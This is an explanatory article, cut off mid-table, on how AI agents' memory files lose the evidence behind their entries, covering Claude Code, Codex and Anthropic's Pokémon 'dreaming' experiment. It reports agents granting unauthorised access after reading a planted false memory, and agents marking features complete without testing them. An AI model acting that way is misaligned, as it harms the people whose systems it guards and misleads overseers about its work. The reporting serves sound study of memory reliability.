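# How AI agents' memory files turn reasoning into stored beliefs, and whether the reasons can be recovered

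## What a memory file is and what is lost when one is written

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or fills its context window. Many agents now also keep notes between runs. An agent might write down that a test suite needs a certain setting, or that a user prefers short answers, and weeks later the same agent or another copy of it reads the note and acts on it. A memory file is text of this kind, which an agent writes in one run and software loads or searches in later runs. Each statement in it is an entry.

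An entry in a memory file usually leaves out the observations and reasoning that led to it. An agent that reads the entry later treats it as true, and an engineer who suspects it is false may have no way to find out why anyone believed it. For example, an entry might be "the staging database rejects writes", where the staging database is a copy of a live system that engineers use to test changes. This entry is short, useful and plausible, but it could be based on almost no evidence or a great deal.

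### Why agents keep notes

A language model works only from its trained weights and its context, the text it can read when it produces its next words. Developers measure the context's maximum length, the context window, in tokens, or pieces of words. Windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens are common and some models accept a million, but long tasks outgrow them. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software repairs. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts the same text again each time the model rereads it. Even so, *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated file reads, logs and edits can exhaust a 200,000-token window in realistic work.

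The other reason is that sessions end. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it begins with an empty context apart from whatever the software loads into it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the older arrangement as episodic, meaning that the agent does its task and resets, losing its observations, trusted tool results and abandoned sub-goals. A transcript, the verbatim record of messages, tool calls, results and any saved reasoning, may remain on disk, but the next session does not normally start by reading it. Without notes, an agent that learned how a company's servers behave on Monday will have to learn it again on Tuesday.

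### Weights, context, compaction and memory

A memory file is easy to confuse with four other things. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes inside it. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) observes that knowledge in the weights is implicit and hard to inspect, and current production systems cannot reliably change it one record at a time. A memory file does not change the weights. According to *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), it affects behaviour only through the text that the system retrieves and gives to the model. An engineer can therefore open the file, read the line about the staging database and delete it.

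Unlike a memory file, context disappears when the session ends. If the context grows too long during a session, software replaces the older part with a summary so that the same work can continue, a process called compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains how this works in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The model summarises its message history, then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide for Anthropic's developers, calls compaction "lossy by design". She writes that a token count triggers compaction, whereas the model decides when to write to memory and does so by calling a tool.

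Finally, consolidation rewrites stored entries between sessions by merging, correcting or deleting them. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes Anthropic's version, "dreaming", as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates what they hold. Compaction, note-taking and consolidation all shorten a record, so they can all lose the same kinds of detail. But a bad compaction summary usually lasts only as long as its session, while a bad memory entry can last for months.

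### From a timeout to a belief

On Monday an agent has to test a change to a table of customers. It sends one write command to the staging database and observes a timeout after thirty seconds. It reasons that the network may be slow, another process may have locked the table, or someone may have made the database read-only. It settles on the last explanation because reads have worked all morning, and runs its test on a local copy. Before the session ends, it adds the line "the staging database rejects writes" to its memory file.

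The wording already contains a small error. It describes a timeout as a rejection, although no answer arrived, and so presents the agent's guess about the cause as fact.

On Thursday a new session starts, and the software loads the memory file. The agent, now on a different task, believes the database is closed, so it plans around it and does not try a write. Nothing else in that session is likely to correct the entry, because the note was kept so that the agent could avoid the attempt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that, for agents in general, much of the work that memory saves is checking.

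Suppose instead that, starting on Monday, the agent tries forty writes over two days, from three machines and with two accounts, and each one fails with a permission error. The agent asks the administrator, who says that staging is read-only until an audit ends. The agent then writes in its memory file, "the staging database rejects writes."

Ding and colleagues describe a lifecycle for stored information in which an agent observes, writes, validates, organises, retrieves and acts. They call validation the missing gate. In both versions of Monday, the agent goes straight from writing to later reuse. With a validation step, the timeout would have been the point for the agent to stop and send a second write.

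### Two histories, one sentence

Call everything that happened before the entry its history, H, and call the step that turns a history into an entry C. The timeout history H₁ and the administrator history H₂ are different, yet

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Chai and colleagues describe compaction as a many-to-one map, in which different histories can produce the same entry. No reader, however able, can tell from the entry alone which history produced it.

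Wang and colleagues compare two memory stores that differ only in a record the reader cannot see. The reader sees the same text in both cases, so it makes the same decision (or, if it chooses at random, chooses with the same probabilities), but no single decision is right in both. On Thursday, the agent reads the same sentence whether the entry came from the timeout or the administrator, but it should try again in the first case and leave the database alone in the second.

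Background knowledge is of limited help. A reader who knows that agents often write such lines after a single failure may discount the entry. But if the agent would write the same sentence after either history, reading it doesn't change how likely each history is.

Information theory has a general result behind this, the data-processing inequality, which Petrov and colleagues, who work for a company that builds memory software, apply to the writing of memories. In words: processing a record cannot increase the information it carries about any question. Let Z be the entry made from the history H, and let A be the answer to some later question. Then

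I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; H),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the two histories are equally likely and the later question is whether an administrator confirmed the restriction. The full history settles it and so carries one bit of information about the answer. The sentence carries none.

The inequality permits equality, and a longer entry with the words "confirmed by the administrator" would have kept the whole bit. But the writer must choose the words before anyone has asked the question. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the write-before-query barrier in *From Lossy to Verified*, and give the example of an allergy that is left out of a summary because it did not matter at the time. The theorem also doesn't account for ease of use. A model may answer better from one clear line than from a hundred pages that contain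 the same fact, even though the pages hold more information. And the argument applies only to a reader who has just the sentence. Anyone who can open the transcript or try a write has more evidence.

### What drops out

The details that separate the two Mondays are of the kinds that memory writing commonly removes.

| Detail | The timeout history | The administrator history |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A guess, the likeliest of three | Near certainty |
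| Date | Monday morning | Two days of attempts; holds until the audit ends |
| Scope | One table, one account | Three machines, two accounts |
| Rejected alternatives | Slow network and locked table, neither ruled out | Faulty machine and bad account, both unlikely after the trials |
| Reliability of the source | A tool that got no reply | Error messages from the database and the person in charge of it |
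| Observed, inferred or told | Inferred from silence | Observed forty times, then told |

Developers tune memory systems for short text, speed and successful retrieval, and each of these aims rewards removing words that do not carry the answer. Kwon (2026) argues in *Explicit, Not Longer* that hedges, attributions and dates are such words, so they are lost first. English makes them easier to drop because it leaves them optional. Kwon contrasts it with the many languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. A speaker of such a language would have to choose one of these to write the staging entry.

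Kwon proposes imitating those languages by giving each note labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. Kwon wrote sixty claims in two forms, with the same qualification either in a labelled field or in a parenthesis, and had a model compress them among other notes. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of trials when it was in a field and 14.4% when it was in a parenthesis. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the parenthesis longer did not help. The models had to compress eight notes into 25 words or 12, so the absolute rates don't show how often qualifications would survive in ordinary use, but the field did better with both models.

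The loss can change what an agent does. In separate experiments reported in *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave an agent that controls access to a system the false memory that a user named Alice was an administrator. When the memory was a flat assertion, all five models tested granted unauthorised access on 81% of requests. When it was "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none and the other three between 24% and 40%. Naming the source made much less difference. When "a user states" preceded the claim, four of the five models behaved almost exactly as before. A single author built these scenarios by hand, and the percentages depend on the mix of requests, but the ordering is still informative. A "probably" in the staging entry might well have prompted Thursday's agent to go back and try a write, while "according to Monday's session" would mainly have helped a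 person investigating later.

Losing the date causes a separate problem. Kwon gave two commercial memory products conversations in which Alice really had been promoted, but withheld a later session in which she lost the role. Both products kept the promotion as a plain fact with no sign of its age, and the agent went on granting access on 69% and 75% of requests. The last row of the table matters for similar reasons. According to *WorldLines* (2026), a system that puts a robot's whole record into one text memory cannot reliably separate what the robot saw from what someone reported, or from a state that has since changed.

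Repeated rewriting makes these losses worse. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the way each pass discards rare details until a generic version of events remains. A system can also lose details that it was designed to store. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that recorded how many observations supported each entry. An early version of its consolidation step rebuilt merged entries from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the count. In such a system, the claim based on the forty refusals would have remained, but without the number.

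### Origin, support and cause

An engineer who doubts the staging entry on Friday can ask where it came from (its origin), whether that source justifies it (its support), and whether that source and the recorded reasoning actually produced it (its cause). A record of the sources and steps behind an entry is its provenance. Ding and colleagues take this to mean the source, the timestamp and the transformation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also calls for a memory's updates, retrievals, validity and later influence to stay open to inspection. A good link to the source does not answer all three questions, as the staging entry shows.

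Suppose the entry is tagged with Monday's session and the step number. The engineer follows the tag and finds one timeout. The tag gives only the entry's origin, so the engineer must still judge, from knowledge of databases, whether a single timeout justifies the word "rejects" when the database had answered reads all morning.

Or suppose there is no tag, but the engineer finds a server log with forty refused writes. The log would justify the entry, but the agent may never have seen it. The agent may have copied the entry from another agent's notes, in which case the engineer has found a good reason for the entry without finding where it came from.

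It is harder to determine what caused the agent to write the line than what supports it. Suppose the tag leads to the session with the forty errors and the administrator's reply, which amply support the line. The agent may still have simply repeated the line from an older memory file that was also in the session's context. To find out, the engineer would have to rerun the session without the errors and the reply and see whether the line still appeared, probably many times, since a model's output varies from run to run. The agent's written reasoning would help only if it were faithful, meaning that it reflected what determined the output. Outsiders often cannot read that reasoning. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out closed models because their makers usually encrypt it.

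The engineer can also find the cause first. If the line stops appearing when the engineer reruns the session without the team's chat channel, something in the channel caused the agent to write it. The engineer still doesn't know who posted it or whether that person had any grounds for it.

Whether the entry is true is a separate question from these three. If the audit ends on Friday and the administrator reopens the database, the entry is false, even though its origin is known, its support is good and its cause is confirmed. Wang and colleagues study failures of this type. In one of their simulated histories, an agent records that a software library passed verification, which depended on a valid signing key. Twenty-two sessions later the user mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library, and the old verdict stays in memory. They also observe that an agent has the grounds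 for a verdict in view when it reaches it, but has usually lost sight of them by the time contrary news arrives. The easiest time to record why the staging database seemed closed was therefore Monday.

### The case for short notes

An agent could reread its full history instead of relying on a memory file, but that costs money. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared a system that extracts facts with one that passes the model the full conversation each time. On one test, the conversations averaged about 101,600 tokens and the extracted facts about 2,900. At that length, the fact system became cheaper after about ten questions and had saved 26% by twenty, even with a 90% discount on text the model had recently processed. But it answered only 49% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full history. The accuracy gap was similar on a second test and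 only seven points on a third. The facts were extracted by a small, cheap model, so a more capable one might lose less.

Long histories can also make an agent worse at its job, because a model uses its context less reliably as the context grows. Developers call this context rot. Xia and colleagues gave agents difficult web research questions and found that they gave up, or offered answers they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. Telling them to keep going barely helped. Summarising the history whenever it reached a set length raised the accuracy of one model, GLM-4.7, from 33.8% to 49.0%, though the agent then made more than twice as many tool calls and ran out of turns without an answer in 41.6% of runs. They favour the explanation that traces of failed attempts build up in the context and make the agent more likely to give up or offer an uncertain answer, and that summarising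 helps by removing some of them. But an engineer auditing the agent's work would want to see those traces, because they record the alternatives it rejected.

Anthropic reports that combining a memory tool with clearing old material improved search agents' performance on an internal test by 39%, and *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) lists several methods that shrink the working context three- to tenfold at equal accuracy. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents did best with uncompressed context at every task length, and compression made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Those tasks had many interdependent steps, so an early detail was more likely to matter later than a dead end in a web search would be. Chai and colleagues also raised success on long programming tasks from 43.8% with the usual method, which kept only a summary, to 48.4% by storing the model's processed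 history and recalling parts of it.

The case for short notes is therefore strong on cost and mixed on performance, but both points concern only what the model reads at each step. A transcript stored on disk takes up no context and doesn't distract the agent unless it is loaded. A developer can load the one-line note about the staging database on Thursday and still keep Monday's transcript, with its forty errors or single timeout, for an engineer who needs it on Friday.

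## Coding assistants whose notes outlast their transcripts

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both save transcripts and write notes for later sessions. By default, Claude Code deletes the transcript of a terminal session after 30 days but keeps its notes until someone removes them. Codex can keep its transcripts far longer and links its notes to them, but it builds the lasting notes from summaries.

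### Instructions and notes in Claude Code

Claude Code loads text from two places at the start of each session. One is CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions such as build commands and coding conventions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the user writes this file, but can also ask Claude to add a line or use the /init command to have Claude inspect the code and draft the file. Claude Code loads the whole file unless it is larger than 4 MiB. Anthropic suggests keeping it under 200 lines, because long files use up context and Claude follows them less reliably.

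The other is auto memory, a folder of notes that Claude writes on its own while it works. It is on by default in local sessions. Claude saves a note if it judges that the information would be useful in a future conversation, and labels it as one of four kinds: facts about the user, the user's corrections and approvals, project decisions and deadlines, or pointers to outside resources such as an issue tracker. Each note has its own file and one line in an index called MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads only the index at the start of a session, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, and Claude opens the note files when it needs them.

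The staging entry would probably be a project note. Its file might describe the timeout in full, but Thursday's agent would start with only the line in the index. An agent that reads "the staging database rejects writes" and has no reason to doubt it may never open the file.

Anthropic also says that Claude skips anything it can work out from the code, such as file paths or the fix for a bug. This keeps the notes short, but it also means that auto memory consists largely of things an agent can't check against the code. An agent could correct a wrong note about a file path by looking, but to check a note that the user rejected a design in June, it would need the conversation where that happened.

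If a note's file begins with a header block, Claude Code uses a field there called `modified` to record when Claude last wrote the file. Anthropic presents this time as a sign of how current the fact is. But if Claude shortens the staging note in December without testing the database, the note gets a December date even though its only evidence is still a timeout from October. Anthropic's documentation mentions no field for the session that produced a note and no history of edits, so an engineer can't count on having either.

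### How Codex writes its memories

Codex also separates instructions from notes. OpenAI's user guide, *Memories*, advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in the instruction file AGENTS.md or in other documents in the repository. Several coding agents can read AGENTS.md, though by default Claude Code does so only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Codex's own memories are off by default, and at launch OpenAI did not offer them in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

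Claude writes notes while it works, whereas Codex writes them in the background after a session has been idle. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a technical readme for the same feature, describes two phases. The first begins when a user starts a new session and Codex looks for earlier ones that are ready. By default, these must have been idle for at least six hours and be at most 30 days old, according to *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026). Codex filters each transcript down to the parts relevant to memory and sends them to a model, which writes a detailed note and a summary. In the second phase, a consolidation agent merges the notes from many sessions into a handbook, MEMORY.md, and a brief overview. Codex loads the overview at the start of later sessions, cut to 5,000 tokens according to *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026).

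If Monday's session ended at 5 p.m., Codex could process it from 11 p.m. and would do so when the developer next started a session, perhaps on Tuesday morning. Because of this delay, if a second write to staging had succeeded at 4 p.m., the model writing the note would have both results, whereas Claude, saving a note at noon, would have only the earlier timeout. However, the consolidation agent has no network access, so it could not send a test write to check a doubtful entry.

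Codex also does more to record where an entry came from. *Memory Writing Agent*, an unofficial copy of the consolidation prompt posted on a personal website, instructs the agent to list the session summaries behind each task in the handbook, with the path of the original transcript, the date of its last update and a session identifier. The agent must also avoid turning one-off impressions into lasting entries, keep the original wording where possible, and state its uncertainty when evidence conflicts. OpenAI may have changed the prompt since, and a model doesn't always follow its instructions. Still, an entry in this format would let an engineer go straight to Monday's session.

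| | CLAUDE.md | Claude Code auto memory | Codex memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | People, sometimes Claude | Claude | A model, then a consolidation agent |
| Time of writing | Any time | During the session | After the session has been idle, six hours by default |
| Loaded at the start | Whole file, up to 4 MiB | Index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB | Overview, up to 5,000 tokens |
| Date | From version control | Last write to the note | Last update of each source session |
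| Link to the session | None | None documented | Transcript path and session identifier |
| Edit history | Yes, if the team commits the file | None documented | Only changes since the last consolidation |

### What remains after 10, 40 and 400 days

Claude Code saves its transcripts as plain text on the user's machine. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reported having 379 MB of them. The transcripts are in the same project folder as the notes, but they have a 30-day limit and the notes don't. Claude Code deletes expired transcripts when it starts up, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, so an old transcript can survive on a machine where nobody opens the program. Recent versions keep transcripts of sessions from Anthropic's desktop app indefinitely unless the user or the employer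 sets a limit.

Anthropic also keeps copies on its servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard period of 30 days for business customers, some of whom can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing. Individual subscribers' data is kept for 30 days, or five years if they allow Anthropic to train on it. The five-year copies are for model development and safety work, so a subscriber shouldn't expect to be able to search them for an old timeout. In some other business products, Anthropic keeps coding sessions so that customers can return to them.

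OpenAI, by contrast, saves each Codex chat until the user deletes it, if the user is signed in to ChatGPT, according to its *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has to keep the chat for security, safety or legal reasons.

Suppose the Monday of the timeout was 5 October 2026, and that nobody has changed the default settings.

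| Record | Day 10: 15 October 2026 | Day 40: 14 November 2026 | Day 400: 9 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code note | Present | Present | Present, unless someone edits or deletes it |
| Claude Code transcript, terminal session | Present | Gone, if anyone has started the program since 4 November | Gone, on the same condition |
| Anthropic's server copy, standard business terms | Present | Gone | Gone |
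| Anthropic's server copy, subscriber who allows training | Present | Present | Present, but kept for Anthropic's use |
| Codex note, if memories are on | Present, if Codex has processed the session | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| Codex chat, signed-in user | Present | Present | Present, unless the user deletes it |

On day 10, an engineer who doubts the Claude Code note can search the transcripts for its wording and find the session in which it was written. The engineer can then see how weak the note's support is, and still has the material for a rerun to test the cause.

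By day 40 the engineer has only the note and the date it was last written. The engineer can still send a write to staging to see whether the entry is true now, but that won't show why the agent believed it in October, or whether an administrator had closed the database for a reason that still holds. The problem is worse for a note about a rejected design, because no test can replace the conversation. By day 400 nothing more has expired, but the people involved are less likely to remember what happened.

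Codex notes can also disappear before their sources do. Codex ranks the notes from past sessions by how often later agents have used them, and leaves out those that have gone unused for too long. Vaughan explains that agents must cite the memories they rely on, and that each citation adds to the count. When a session drops out of the selection, the consolidation prompt instructs the agent to delete anything based only on that session. This removes clutter, but the ranking doesn't measure whether a note is true. If five agents cite the staging entry as their reason for not trying a write, the entry moves up the ranking even though none of them has checked it.

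Some Claude Code users have complained on GitHub that their transcripts vanished under its 30-day rule, dev.ua reports, citing The Register. Anthropic replied that the limit was a documented security measure, because transcripts can contain source code and passwords. Claude Code does not encrypt the transcripts, and if an agent reads a file of credentials, they go into the transcript in full. Anyone who accepts that risk can change the setting, and Willison gives a value of 99,999 days, or about 274 years. A company may also have legal duties to keep or erase such records. A simpler precaution is to copy the evidence, here the error message and the time, into the note's file while the transcript still exists.

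### What version control adds

Teams usually keep a project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the same repository as the code, so Git, the version control system, saves every committed change to it. `git blame` lists who last changed each line, when, and in which commit. For a line about staging in CLAUDE.md, Git might show that a developer called Priya committed it on 5 October with the message "update CLAUDE.md". An engineer can also see the earlier wording and any other files changed in the same commit.

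Git has no record of the reason unless Priya wrote it in the commit message. Her name can also be misleading, because if Claude wrote the line and she committed it with twenty other changes, Git may list her as the line's only author. The date is probably the most useful part, since the engineer can use it to choose which day's transcripts to search, provided that day was less than 30 days ago.

The simplest fix is to put the reason in the file. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) recommends this for important decisions and gives the example of a rule about the format of error messages. A contributor can follow the rule without knowing why it exists, but one who knows that other programs read the error code can also tell when a change in those programs makes the rule obsolete.

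Priya could record the reason in CLAUDE.md without using up context. Claude Code strips out HTML comments that stand on their own lines before it loads the file, so she could put the date, the error message and the administrator's name in a comment under the staging line. Claude would see the comment only if it opened the file with its reading tool, so the comment would help the engineer on Friday more than the agent on Thursday.

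None of this covers auto memory, which by default stays outside the repository, on one machine. Users can move the folder, so they could put it under version control too. Codex uses Git inside its memory folder, but only to work out what has changed since the last consolidation. After each successful run, it resets the history so that Git doesn't retain deleted content, which leaves only the latest baseline in the repository.

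### From a summary to a permanent entry

An agent can also lose the evidence for a note long before anyone deletes a transcript. Suppose Monday's session in Claude Code is long.

1. At 11:00 the write to staging times out. The result enters the agent's context, and Claude Code saves it to the transcript.
2. At 15:00 the context is nearly full. Claude summarises the conversation so far, and the summary includes the sentence "Staging does not accept writes; tests moved to a local copy."
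3. Claude Code replaces the conversation with the summary. It also reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md and the auto memory index from disk.
4. At 17:00 Claude decides that the staging problem is worth remembering. The timeout is no longer in its context, so it works from the summary and writes "the staging database rejects writes".
5. On Thursday a new session loads that line.

The agent at 17:00 has made no further mistake, since its entry fairly paraphrases the only text it had. If asked for its reasons, it would give only the summary. The original timeout should still be in the transcript, but an engineer would have to find the right session within 30 days and read back past the summary.

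Compaction also preserves old notes more reliably than new evidence. Claude Code reloads the notes from disk, word for word, each time it compacts a session, but what the user has said during the session survives only if the summary includes it. Suppose the user mentions that staging is open again, and Claude doesn't update its memory. If the next summary omits the remark, Claude will continue with the old note and no trace of the correction. Anthropic tells users who lose instructions this way to put them in CLAUDE.md, and corrections to a note likewise belong in the note itself.

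Codex instructs its consolidation agent, in the prompt, not to open the original transcripts, so the agent normally writes lasting entries from the notes and summaries produced in the first phase. The overview that later agents see is a condensed version of the handbook, so a claim can go through three rounds of writing between the session and the overview. The links to the original sessions matter more in Codex because its own consolidation agent doesn't follow them.

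### Progress files

In projects that span many sessions, an agent may need a note to know what to do next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes one arrangement for building software. In the first session, the agent sets up a Git repository, a progress file and a list of the features the program needs, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and recent commits, works on a feature, commits the result and updates the file for the next session.

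Anthropic introduced the feature list because later agents sometimes saw how much work had been done on a half-built program and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly, so sessions begin with a basic test of the running program. If the progress file lists login as working, the agent can try to log in. This validation step was missing on both Mondays. It works because the agent can run the feature in question, but it would not help with a note about why the team chose one login system over another.

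### When one rewrite loses the store

A memory file with a size limit has to be shortened as it grows. When the index file, MEMORY.md, approaches its limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to keep each entry to one line and to merge or drop stale ones. Past the limit, it returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because later sessions would not load anything beyond that point.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a rewrite can damage an agent's notes. The agent learned from experience by keeping a store of written lessons, and after each step a model rewrote the entire store to include what it had just learned. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for things like email and payments. At step 60 the store had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next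 step the model cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no store.

Sixty steps of lessons had raised the agent's score by three points, but one rewrite of its notes dropped the score to 6.6 points below what it was without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. A fragment of advice may mislead an agent and leave it worse off than no advice would, though some of a gap this small could be chance.

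The paper proposes editing the store item by item instead of rewriting it whole. Each lesson becomes a separate item with its own identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. One model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes a few items to add or change. Ordinary code then merges the changes, so no single model output can replace the whole store. A separate step removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, this system scored an average of 7.6 points higher than an earlier method that rewrote its memory, but the two differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of incremental edits.

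The collapse is a 2025 result from a single illustrated run. It shows that a model can destroy a store in one step, but not how often this happens, and newer models may be better at keeping text they have been told to keep. The products also offer some protection. A bad rewrite of Claude Code's index leaves the separate note files in place, although Claude may not open a file that the index no longer lists. Codex gives its consolidation agent a list of what has changed since the last run and instructs it to leave unaffected material alone, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues recommend.

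Incremental editing preserves whatever is in the store, including mistakes. The staging line could survive sixty careful updates unchanged and still be based on a single timeout. An agent or engineer would have to check the transcript to find that out, and Claude Code keeps transcripts for only about a month by default.

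## Claude's Pokémon notes, corrected from the session log

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes a case in which a model went back to the transcript and found that one of its notes was wrong. While playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain and got lost as a result. It reached the next city after a consolidation run corrected the note.

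Anthropic calls such a run dreaming. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean developers, traces the idea to "sleep-time compute". Researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a model could use the idle time between interactions to organise information it will need later. Anthropic applies this to four layers of text: transcripts, notes, a wiki or similar set of linked pages, and the short text that software loads at the start of every session. During a dream, a model corrects notes, merges duplicates, links pages and chooses what to load at the start.

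An agent in the middle of a task faces the write-before-query barrier because it isn't yet clear what information it will need. A dreaming model also writes before the next query, but the outcome of the last task is available to it.

### A building on the wrong side of the mountain

In *Pokémon Red*, the player travels between cities and earns badges by defeating gym leaders, so the number of badges is a useful measure of progress. Mt. Moon is a cave system on the way to Cerulean City. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian press report, explains that the entrance is on the west side and the exit is on the east. There is a one-way ledge near the entrance. A player who steps off it lands on the road that led to the mountain and can't climb back up the ledge.

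Qubit describes what happened as follows.

1. Claude used the Pokémon Center by the cave entrance, a building where players heal their Pokémon, as a landmark. It wrote in its notes that the building stood on the east side of the mountain.
2. When Claude walked out of the building, it therefore believed that it had already crossed Mt. Moon.
3. It fell off the same ledge three times. After the third fall it walked back to the previous city, and it never reached Cerulean City.
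4. The researchers ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared its notes with the verbatim log of the session, noticed the mistake and corrected the entry.
5. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back to the cave and arrived in Cerulean City after slightly fewer than 2,000 steps.

In the staging example, the false entry went uncorrected because the agent stopped trying to write to the database. The Pokémon agent kept acting, and every fall put it back on the road it had come from, but it still didn't correct its note. It apparently trusted the note more than the evidence of where it landed. An agent can therefore keep a false entry even when it repeatedly sees evidence against it.

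The transcript showed that the note had no support. If Claude reached the building before crossing the cave, the building could not be on the far side. The log may not explain why Claude wrote "east". Claude might have misread the screen or confused the entrance with the exit. It could correct the entry without knowing the cause, but it might then make the same mistake at the next mountain.

This repair was also easier than many others would be, because the building doesn't move and the session had recorded where it was. If a model dreamed about the staging database, it would find a single timeout in Monday's transcript. It could change "the staging database rejects writes" to "one write timed out on Monday, cause unknown". That would improve the note, but the model still couldn't learn from the transcript whether the database was accepting writes, then or now.

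### What one pair of runs can show

Qubit describes one run with the false note and one with the corrected note, as does Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Neither mentions any repeats. Suppose the correction made no difference at all, and that the agent reaches Cerulean City with probability p in any run. The chance that the uncorrected run fails and the corrected run succeeds is then

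p(1 − p),

which is 1/4 at its highest, when p is 1/2. Luck alone could therefore produce this result up to a quarter of the time.

Agents sometimes get through Mt. Moon without dreaming. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, one of its employees livestreamed the model playing Pokémon. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, the second attempt got through the cave and reached Vermilion City, with two badges. The livestream shows how much runs can differ, but it used a different set-up, so its results don't give a value for p in Anthropic's experiment.

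How the uncorrected run failed is better evidence that the note was responsible than the failure itself. An agent that believes it has already crossed the mountain will make a particular kind of mistake, and Claude made that mistake three times in the same place. The three failures were not independent, since they happened in one run with one set of notes, but the note explains them much better than general bad luck does.

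Two further runs would make the case stronger. In the first, a researcher would correct only the line about the Pokémon Center by hand, because a dreaming model may also reorganise other notes and the agent may have benefited from that. In the second, the model would dream without access to the transcript. If it still corrected the entry, it must have worked out the answer from the other notes or from what it already knew about the game, and the transcript would matter less than it seems to.

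Anthropic also sells the service that includes dreaming, and it chose which episode to publish. One successful repair doesn't show how many false notes dreaming misses or how many true notes it spoils, which a developer would want to know before using it.

### Four hundred files and ten

Anthropic also used *Pokémon Red* to compare how two models take notes. Each model started with a folder where it could write anything and read it later. After about 10,000 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one badge and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had four.

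According to Qubit, Sonnet 3.7 wrote down almost everything, often with a separate file for each battle, item or character. It ended up with 413 files in 225 folders, containing nearly a million characters. Fable 5 had ten files with about 43,000 characters. The headline of 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, gives nine files. Qubit, Thomas, Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* all give ten.

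Sonnet spent more and more time tidying its notes, which soon went out of date because the game state kept changing. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mostly recorded things the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. It didn't need to write down its money or its position on the map, because it could read both from the screen.

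We can't conclude from this comparison that Fable 5 won more badges because it kept fewer notes. Thomas points out that Anthropic compared one game per model. The models are also more than a year apart, and Fable 5 may be better at reading the screen, planning a route and winning battles. To separate note-taking from general ability, Anthropic could give Fable 5 the 413 files that Sonnet wrote, or limit Sonnet to ten files, and see how the number of badges changes. The 17 wasted steps are more direct evidence that keeping too many notes is harmful, though they are a tiny share of the 10,000 steps.

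Anthropic had earlier used Claude's Pokémon notes as an example of successful memory in its guide to context engineering. It praised the agent for keeping maps, combat strategies and exact tallies, including how many steps it had spent training one Pokémon. The maps and strategies would stay useful for a long time, but the step tally would be out of date as soon as the agent took another step.

Fable 5's approach has the same drawback as Claude Code's auto memory. An agent that records only what it can't look up has little besides the transcript to check its notes against. The false note about the Pokémon Center was relatively easy to check, because the agent could read its own position from the screen and might have caught the error without the log. A false note about why an earlier strategy failed would be much harder to catch.

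### Notes written after seeing the answer

Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench, tests whether an agent improves over a series of related tasks. In the part that Anthropic used, the agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it receives the correct answer and can write notes. Park explains that every question begins in a new session, so the agent carries forward only the files in its memory folder. Anthropic compared each model's average reward with and without this memory.

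| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
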